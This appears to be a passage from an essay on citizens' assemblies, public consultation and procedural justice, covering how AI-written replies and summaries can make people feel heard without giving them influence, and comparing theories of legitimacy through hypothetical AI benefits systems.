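A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss an issue and make a recommendation. Governments are usually free to reject it. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2024), in *Scaling Up?*, tested how the wider public reacts when a government rejects an assembly's recommendation. They chose Ireland because it had held several assemblies, on subjects including abortion, and its governments had acted on only some of the recommendations.

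The 1,309 participants first said whether Ireland should introduce a universal basic income, which would pay every adult €200 a week. They then read an invented account of how the country had decided the question, and the decision always went against them. A third read about a decision made without an assembly. Another third read that an assembly had recommended the decision that followed. The rest read that an assembly had taken their side, but parliament or the voters in a referendum had overruled it. The table gives the estimated averages when parliament made the decision, on scales from 0 to 10.

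| | Fairness of the procedure | Willingness to accept the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Assembly overruled | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Assembly's advice followed | 5.7 | 6.2 |

An assembly raised fairness ratings by 0.37 of a standard deviation when its advice prevailed and by 0.17 when it was overruled. It significantly raised people's willingness to accept the decision only when its advice prevailed. Overruling the assembly therefore removed much of its benefit but did no measurable harm, whether parliament or the voters overruled it. Letting voters decide in a referendum raised fairness ratings by about 1.5 points, more than an assembly did.

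Germann and colleagues found no frustration effect, but their experiment lacked most of the conditions for one. Participants read about a single decision by a government that had not promised to follow the advice. They had not served on the assembly, and a member who had given up several weekends might react more strongly. Many also did not read closely, and 34% of those who read about an assembly could not recall its recommendation. However, the results were similar among participants who remembered everything.

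Every participant was given a decision they opposed, so when the government followed an assembly's advice, the assembly had also disagreed with the participant. Participants may have accepted the decision more readily because well-informed fellow citizens had reached the same conclusion, rather than because the government had listened to them.

Holding an assembly changed the ratings only of people with little trust in politicians. This is encouraging for governments that want to win over sceptics, but sceptics also seem the most likely to suspect a pretence. According to Germann and colleagues, a parallel Belgian experiment by van Dijk and Lefevere found that overruling both of an assembly's recommendations did more damage than overruling one. Neither experiment tested what happens when a government overrules assemblies repeatedly, which Germann and colleagues think could cause a backlash.

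### What AI changes

AI makes it much easier to appear attentive. Suppose a council receives 10,000 replies to a consultation. An official who spent 15 minutes reading and answering each one would need 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A language model could write 10,000 courteous, individual answers in an afternoon. But if the residents want a bus route restored, running it would still cost the council as much as before.

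When officials wrote replies themselves, a detailed reply was some evidence that the official had read the resident's letter. An automated reply shows only that software processed it. Residents may not notice the difference, at least at first. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the AI interviewer made people feel much more heard but hardly changed whether they thought the proposals reflected their views.

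A fluent summary can also make it hard to tell whether a view was acted on or only recorded. A model asked to write a consultation report may produce the sentence "Residents raised concerns about disabled access, which informed the final design". The first half may be accurate, but the model can write the second half without any information about whether the designers changed anything. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, people rated how well summaries represented their opinion, how informative and neutral the summaries were, and how suitable they were for making policy. A summary could score well on all four even if no minister ever read it. Asking a second model to check the summary would not solve this problem. The check may not even show whether participants think the summary represents them, because general-purpose models predict people's ratings poorly.

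Organisers can ask a model what residents would say, which can be useful for testing a questionnaire. This becomes a pretence if they report the results as the public's views rather than as a simulation, because the residents have had no voice at all. The simulated replies would also be a poor substitute, since model-written comments contain far fewer personal experiences than real ones.

Participants can be fake as well. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US communications regulator about its 2017 net neutrality proposal were fake. Language models make such comments harder to recognise because each can be worded differently. An authority that expects many fake comments has a legitimate reason to check who is writing, but also an excuse to discount genuine objections.

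### What organisers promised and what changed

Complaints about empty participation are older than AI. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as tokenism unless citizens had some assurance that officials would act on their views. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which AI developers involve outsiders to make a project look more democratic than it is.

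From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies and agreed to be bound by the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook then had about a billion users, so the result would have been binding only if some 300 million had voted, and the company went ahead with the changes. It had announced the threshold in advance, and it argued that the system had encouraged quantity over quality in users' comments. But users have almost no prospect of influence through a vote that can count only if 300 million of them take part.

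AI companies have usually promised the public less influence. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They presented this as research and trained an experimental model on the results. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. The public therefore had a real but small influence, and Anthropic decided its extent.

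OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour, and found that the answers mostly agreed with it. Where they differed, OpenAI changed the Model Spec in some cases but not others. It also published the data, which lets outsiders examine how it used people's answers. However, the company chose the questions and decided which disagreements justified a change. Agreement with an existing policy is also weak evidence of influence, since the policy would have been the same without the survey.

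The British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025, could easily have seemed a pretence, because the government said at the start that it preferred to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. In a progress statement that December, it reported that 3% of people who answered online supported this option, while 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case. By March 2026 it no longer had a preferred option. The responses were probably not the only reason, because the House of Lords had also repeatedly challenged the policy, and respondents did not get the licensing law that most of them wanted. Still, the government was able to abandon a preference it had stated in advance, and opponents knew from the start what they had to argue against.

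President Emmanuel Macron promised France's Citizens' Convention for Climate too much when he said he would pass on its proposals "without filter". Germann and colleagues report that the government rejected 53% of them and weakened or otherwise modified another 37%, which leaves about a tenth intact. If the government had promised only to consider the proposals, it might have adopted the same ones and caused less resentment.

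An organisation can also grant a request and then make the concession worthless. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) summarises research at the business school HEC Paris on "voice veneer", in which employers appear to value workers' input while sidelining those who speak up. Puppeteers at Disney's California theme parks campaigned for better conditions after the company switched to cheaper, less comfortable puppets. Disney agreed to a labour contract, then phased out the puppet shows. A company may have commercial reasons to close a show, so the closure alone does not prove that the negotiations were insincere, but the practical result for the puppeteers was the same either way.

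Organisers have a reasonable defence against some of these complaints. People who respond to consultations contradict one another, so no government could do what they all ask. They are also seldom a fair sample of the public, and an elected government also answers to people who did not respond. Germann and colleagues cite survey evidence that citizens think assemblies' recommendations should not be binding.

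Effective participation can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and others helped to redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. The process took 20 years and many rounds of comments. The new algorithm weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. Tessler and colleagues hope that AI could make such consultations much faster. AI could certainly shorten the reading and drafting, but it is less clear whether it could shorten the negotiations between people with conflicting interests, which an organiser in a hurry might skip.

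### Safeguards against pretence

The easiest safeguard is to state, before anyone speaks, what is open to change. English courts have required something like this since a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, in London. A public body that consults must do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information and time, and conscientiously consider what they say. In the timetable experiment, students who knew that the decision was final still preferred commenting to staying silent, which is some evidence that people can value speaking even when they know it won't change the outcome. The experiment did not compare them with students who had been misled, so it cannot show how much goodwill an organiser loses or keeps by being honest.

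Organisers can also trace each point to its effect. For example, a council might publish a table showing that comment 412 was one of eight about disabled access, and that officials added an exemption to the plan on 3 May because of those comments. AI makes such a table affordable for thousands of comments, but it can invent links between comments and changes. If the exemption was already in the April draft, the comments did not cause it. The council should also publish dated drafts so readers can check what changed and when.

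For systems that write the result, a stronger check is to rerun them without certain comments, much as the Habermas Machine's developers withheld critiques. Tessler and colleagues want designers to build fairness rules into such systems and to keep checking that the systems follow them, using interpretability tools, which examine how a model works internally. These methods test whether people had influence. To test whether a published trace makes losers less frustrated, researchers could give it to a random half of participants.

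A duty to respond requires the authority to explain its rejections. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, which has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, parliament must give reasons if it does not follow an assembly's recommendations. Participants in Germann and colleagues' experiment learned that parliament or the voters had overruled the assembly, but not why, so the experiment does not show whether good reasons would have restored the lost benefit. It also did not test the effect of giving no response. Because a model can produce a plausible justification for any rejection, AI weakens this safeguard unless a named official has to approve the reasons.

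Independent auditors could check a sample of comments to see whether their points reached the summary. If the summary had lost the points in 5% of 10,000 comments, an auditor who compared 60 random comments with it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. Researchers have already tested AI summaries similarly. But an audit of the summary cannot show that anyone used it. To check that, the auditor would need the decision-makers' own records, including the date they made up their minds.

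Appeal is the hardest safeguard to adapt to consultations because they involve no separate decision about each participant. It raised ratings of procedural fairness in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment on loans, where a refused borrower can ask the bank to reconsider her case. Organisers of a consultation could instead publish a draft summary and let participants object that it omits their point while there is still time to correct it.

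A challenge after the decision may achieve little. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Haringey council in London had consulted unlawfully about reducing its help with council tax, because it had not told residents about alternatives to the cut. By then the cut had been in force for a year and a half, and the judges did not order a new consultation.

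## Is being seen as fair enough to make a decision legitimate?

The Supreme Court judged Haringey council's consultation by whether the council had given residents the information they needed. A survey showing that residents thought the consultation was fair would not have changed the ruling. Most experiments on AI rely on surveys of this kind, which measure perceived legitimacy. People disagree about how far perceived legitimacy is evidence of normative legitimacy, an authority's actual entitlement to decide.

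### Why perceptions might be the right standard

The people subject to a decision know things about it that nobody else does. An official can count the minutes an interview lasted but is a poor judge of whether it was humiliating. Outsiders also misjudge what people want from a procedure, as MacCoun illustrates with a programme in New Jersey. In the 1980s the state began sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a short arbitration hearing, hoping to reduce the queue for trials, but cases took longer. Few of these cases would have reached trial anyway, while many that lawyers would once have settled privately now went to a hearing, and the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%. Yet the hearings gave litigants something they wanted, as they rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

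Perceived fairness is also easier to measure than justice, since a tribunal can survey its users every year, while philosophers have never agreed on a measure of justice. Perceptions of fairness also seem to affect cooperation. The evidence for this from field trials in policing is weak, but the evidence from civil disputes is better. In 1993 Lind and colleagues studied American litigants who could accept an arbitrator's award or demand a trial. MacCoun reports that their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was than with the size of the award (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). This is still a correlation, but accepting an award has financial consequences, unlike rating a vignette.

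One difficulty is that people may disagree about whether a procedure is fair, and the same people may judge it differently at different times. *Procedural Justice and Policing* (2016) describes research by Roseanna Sommers in which people watched video footage of police officers. Their opinions on whether an officer had made decisions fairly depended significantly on how strongly they already identified with the police. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choosing a procedure in advance wanted the one most likely to give them a good result, but afterwards judged it by how they had been treated. People surveyed before an AI tribunal's rulings might therefore not see it as fair, even if those surveyed afterwards do. Tyler and colleagues trust the later answers because they come from experience. MacCoun suspects that these answers partly reflect people reconciling themselves to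 a result they cannot change.

### Goodwill without fair treatment

False consciousness is a Marxist term for the mistaken beliefs that lead people to accept a social order that harms them. Critics of procedural justice research use it to argue that courtesy and a chance to speak are an easy way to distract people from unfair results. For example, a judge can hold a scrupulously fair hearing and then apply an unjust law. The psychologist Ronald Cohen raised this worry in 1985 about companies that invite employees to take part in decisions. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may offer limited participation to win loyalty. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, accuses researchers of encouraging the belief that procedure matters more than who gets what.

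Evidence shows a real danger that people will see a process as fair even when they can't influence the decision. Students in the timetable experiment valued commenting even on a decision they knew was final, and Lind, Kanfer and Earley inferred that an authority could seem fair even more easily if it hid that the decision was final.

MacCoun describes a 2001 study by Skitka and a colleague in which the fairness of a trial affected people's opinions of the verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. But when people had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however well the court had conducted the trial. A procedure that seems fair is therefore most likely to hide mistakes that people cannot see for themselves. Mistakes in many automated decisions are hard to see because a claimant rarely knows how the system treated similar cases.

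MacCoun suggests investigating false consciousness by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does, which avoids deciding for them what they ought to want. Suppose a benefits office asks claimants how often a letter like theirs changes the result, and their average guess is 30%. When the office reruns its system without the letters, the result changes in 1% of cases. The office could then tell a random half of the claimants the true figure. If that half's average fairness rating fell from 5.4 out of 7 to 3.8 while the other half's stayed the same, much of the original goodwill would have depended on overestimating how often letters change the result.

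### Learning to expect little

People may also rate a procedure highly because they have never known a better one. In research that MacCoun cites, having a voice made less difference to people who find it acceptable for the powerful to be aloof or arrogant, an attitude more common in China and Mexico than in Germany and the United States. Other studies suggest that disadvantaged people readily accept explanations of their position that have no real content, and a language model could produce any number of these.

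MacCoun is not sure how much of the evidence on procedural justice this explanation covers. Many of the strongest findings come from disputes between two ordinary people, where the result has little to do with the social order. Minorities also do not seem unusually attached to fair procedure. In a study of union members, those who identified strongly with their ethnic group and weakly with American society gave fair procedure less weight than others did.

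The criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe (2012), in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, describe another form of acceptance, which researchers call dull compulsion. Prisoners may obey because somebody has to run the prison, the present staff keep providing meals, and there is no alternative. They accept the staff's authority as a fact without thinking it rightful. Someone who depends on the only benefits office in the country may feel the same way about its software. Bottoms and Tankebe admit that it is hard to distinguish this resignation from real approval in surveys. The difference can matter in practice, since people who think the police are legitimate, for instance, are more likely to volunteer information.

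In an invented example, an office switches to automated decisions and its average fairness rating falls to 3.5. Ten years later the rating is 4.5, although the system has not changed. Claimants may have learned that the system is accurate, or they may have become resigned to it and forgotten that officials used to listen. The office could get some evidence by checking whether people who know the system's error rate give higher ratings than people who don't. If they don't, resignation is a more likely explanation.

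### When distrust is correct

A low rating may also be accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) discusses the work of the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who points out that oppressed minorities often see institutions as illegitimate because they rightly see the social order as unjust. Suppose a benefits office uses a system that wrongly refuses 20% of eligible claimants from one ethnic group and 5% of the rest. The office rewrites its letters in a kinder tone, and the first group's fairness rating rises from 3.0 to 4.5. The system still wrongly refuses eligible claimants from that group at four times the rate of the rest, but the group's members are now less likely to complain.

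Bottoms and Tankebe describe a case from 1981, when the London police responded to a rise in street crime in Brixton with an intensive stop-and-search operation. In practice, the police mostly stopped young black men. Widespread anger and then riots followed. Politer searches might have caused less resentment, but they would not have addressed the complaint about whom the police chose to search.

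Distrust can also be mistaken. *The Wolf We Feed* describes the 2020 American presidential election as one of the least procedurally unfair in history, yet false allegations of fraud led many voters to think otherwise. A low fairness rating is therefore a reason to investigate an institution, but it does not prove that the institution is unfair.

### How Tyler and others reply

Tyler mainly replies, as in his podcast interview, that he never offered perceptions of fairness as a test of what is right. MacCoun quotes him as saying in 1990 that such research is "neutral about the quality of the existing legal system". This answers the charge that he confuses people's belief that an authority is legitimate with its being entitled to decide. It also means that his research alone cannot justify an institution in aiming for high fairness ratings.

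Governments have often treated public trust as a goal. *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015) describes a shift in American debate from what is legal or effective in policing to how police conduct affects public trust. This shift is defensible if trust is one aim among several, but not if trust replaces the question of whether the police are acting lawfully.

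MacCoun adds that procedural justice researchers have themselves warned about false consciousness. Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, for example, argued in a 1986 article that people learn from their culture to focus on opportunities to speak instead of actual control over decisions. Scholars in the field also point to the benefits of fair procedure where interests conflict and there is not enough for everyone. Some people will lose even in a perfectly just society, and it is better if they can accept losing.

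Some lawyers would still use people's perceptions as the standard, but would ask about results rather than procedure. *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012) distinguishes between a criminal justice system's legitimacy, which it gains through fair procedure, and its moral credibility, which depends on whether people think its results are just. In the uncommon cases where a system can pursue only one, the article favours moral credibility. This standard would prevent a system from making up for bad results with courteous treatment, but only if the public can recognise that the results are bad.

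### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) uses the term "procedural justice" when classifying procedures by their relation to a just result, not by how people perceive them.

| Kind | Is there a separate standard for the right result? | Does the procedure guarantee that result? | Rawls's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | One person cuts a cake and takes the last piece |
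| Imperfect | Yes | No | A criminal trial |
| Pure | No | Whatever results is fair | A series of fair bets |

If equal shares of a cake are fair, a fair division can be guaranteed by having the person who cuts the cake take the last piece, because she will get the smallest piece unless she cuts evenly. A trial should convict people only if they are guilty, but even a careful court sometimes convicts the innocent. Gambling has no correct distribution of winnings, so any distribution is fair if the bets were fair and voluntary and nobody cheated.

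A court is a case of imperfect procedural justice, and so is a benefits tribunal, because a claimant either meets the legal conditions or does not. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal, but Rawls wants trial procedures to seek the truth in ways consistent with the law's other aims, which could include respect for the person on trial.

Votes are harder to classify. A vote on the name of a new park is close to pure procedural justice, because there is no correct name other than the one the vote picks. A vote on whether to take away a minority's rights resembles a trial, because the majority can get it wrong. A vote on closing a street to cars falls in between. Residents' preferences count for their own sake, but whether ambulances can get through is a question of fact.

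The distinction matters for AI that predicts what people want. Rawls says that pure procedural justice requires somebody to actually carry out the procedure. A result isn't fair just because a fair procedure could have produced it, since fair bets could have produced almost any distribution of money. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 540 of 1,000 residents would vote for one name and 460 for another. The council still could not call the choice fair because the residents had voted for it, since they had not voted. By contrast, if a model correctly predicted who was guilty, its verdicts would at least meet the separate standard that applies to trials.

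### Legitimacy as a dialogue

Bottoms and Tankebe see legitimacy as a continuing exchange. An authority claims the right to rule, the people subject to it respond, and the authority adjusts its claim or its conduct. After the Brixton riots and an official inquiry, for example, the London police changed their recruitment to include more members of ethnic minorities.

A claim to legitimacy also needs a justification. Bottoms and Tankebe draw on the political theorist David Beetham, who held that power over people is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", not because they believe it is legitimate. Under a version of Beetham's test, an authority must get its power from a source its society recognises, use it in ways the society considers justified, and serve a general interest. A claimant might think highly of a system that ignores her hearing, even though she believes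 hearings should count. Her own beliefs would then not justify the system.

In one prison study, a governor asked researchers, "Does all this mean that legitimacy is just about pleasing the prisoners?" They answered that prisoners' demands matter if the wider society's moral standards support them. But a whole society's standards may be evil. Bottoms and Tankebe imagine a parliament that votes, with enthusiastic public support, to kill a minority that makes up 1% of the population.

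To avoid calling this law legitimate, they use the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's argument that some things have a purpose built into their definition. A watch that tells the wrong time is a bad watch, whatever anyone thinks of it. If governments exist partly to provide justice, one that murders its citizens is bad in the same sense. The argument extends easily to a benefits system that refuses eligible people. It helps less where people disagree about the purpose, as they do with social media moderation.

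### An exchange of reasons among equals

Deliberative theorists hold that collective decisions are legitimate when they come from free public reasoning. In Joshua Cohen's ideal, everyone has an equal chance to offer reasons and an equal voice in the decision. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson add that the reasoning should take place in public and that officials should answer people's concerns. Habermas requires that anyone be able to question any claim and that speakers mean what they say.

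By these standards, participants' approval of a statement written by AI is not enough to make it legitimate. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments gave their reasons privately and did not have to respond directly to one another's. A deliberative theorist could welcome the machine as a way to prepare for a discussion but still object to using it as a replacement for one.

Habermas's sincerity condition is also hard to apply to an AI model, because a model that writes "we understand your concern" may have no intention for the sentence to express, honestly or dishonestly. An official who adopts the reply and is ready to defend it can be sincere, which is a reason to make a named person answerable for it.

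Deliberative standards suit consultations better than tribunals, because a litigant and a judge are not equals in making the decision. The duty to answer the litigant's arguments still carries over to tribunals. Waldron and Fuller reach a similar conclusion from their accounts of what a court is.

### Judging procedures by their results

Instrumental theorists value a procedure only for the decisions it produces. This differs from the psychologists' instrumental account, which is about why people want a voice. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds an instrumental theory of authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he judges an authority's legitimacy by whether people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by relying on their own judgment.

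For example, an official has a duty to pay everyone who is eligible. If she decides 85% of claims correctly on her own and 94% by following a system's recommendations, the test supports following the system, even if the public dislikes it. She should also let its recommendation replace her own view of the case, because she would lose some of the benefit if she overruled it whenever she disagreed.

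Applying the test requires a way to tell which decisions are correct. An office can check a payment against a bank record, but for a contested disability claim it may have only another official's opinion. Raz also limits the test to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. That limit would rule out a machine that chose someone's spouse, and perhaps one that chose a town's government.

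### Two benefits systems compared

Suppose two offices each use AI to decide 10,000 disability claims a year. The first office uses a blunt system that sends short, graceless messages but decides 94% of claims correctly. A relevant letter changes its decision in 12% of cases, compared with 1% for an irrelevant letter. The second office uses a courteous system that interviews every claimant warmly and writes considerate reasons, but decides each claim from official records before the interview begins. It is right 85% of the time. Claimants rate the blunt system 3.6 out of 7 for fairness and the courteous one 5.4.

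| Standard | Which system it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness | Courteous | Claimants rate it 1.8 points higher |
| Rawls's imperfect procedural justice | Blunt | It makes 600 mistakes a year instead of 1,500 |
| Bottoms and Tankebe's dialogue | Neither yet | Claimants reject the blunt system, and the courteous one could not justify its interviews to them |
| Deliberative | Blunt, with reservations | Evidence can change its decisions, but its messages explain little |
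| Instrumental | Blunt | It makes 900 fewer mistakes |

Perceptions still matter to an instrumental theorist because they have effects. If 1,000 eligible people didn't apply because they disliked the blunt system, more people would lose out than the 900 its accuracy protects. The first office should therefore improve its messages, and doing so would not disguise anything.

The comparison is too easy, because the blunt system is both more accurate and more responsive. Suppose instead that the official records are excellent and letters from relatives often mislead, so that the courteous system is now right 97% of the time and makes 300 mistakes a year. An instrumental theorist would switch to it, but a deliberative theorist and Fuller would keep the blunt system, because nothing a claimant tells the courteous one can affect her case. They would have to accept 300 more wrong decisions a year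 to preserve a hearing that can affect the outcome. Rawls's classification does not settle the matter, because it does not specify how much accuracy the law's other aims are worth.

The courteous office could at least tell claimants that the system decides from records and that the interview is only to explain the result. This would end the deception, but what claimants said would still not affect the decision. Under Bottoms and Tankebe's approach, the system's legitimacy would then depend on how claimants replied. If they knew the facts and still preferred accurate decisions to interviews that could change the result, the office could justify its system by their own beliefs.

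### Philosophers on decisions made by AI

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand, and that algorithms may reduce participation and understanding even when they improve results. On this view, the courteous system has a problem that raising its accuracy from 97% to 100% would not fix.

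Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) argues that explanations are owed to the members of a political community, who must be able to tell whether those who govern them are using power legitimately and with proper authority. So even if the office sends each claimant a clear letter, it must also be able to explain to the public, including people who will never claim a benefit, how the system works and who authorised it. Such an explanation could expose a pattern of wrongful refusals that no single claimant would notice.

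Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, also denies that accuracy is enough to justify giving AI authority, and proposes a two-stage decision rule. An institution would first exclude any system that violates a minimum right, then compare the rest on accuracy and other measures. If a hearing that can change the result is a minimum right, the office would exclude the courteous system regardless of its accuracy. If it is not, 300 fewer mistakes a year is a strong reason to choose that system. Ahn's rule requires a separate argument for each minimum right, so the office would still have to decide whether such a hearing is one.
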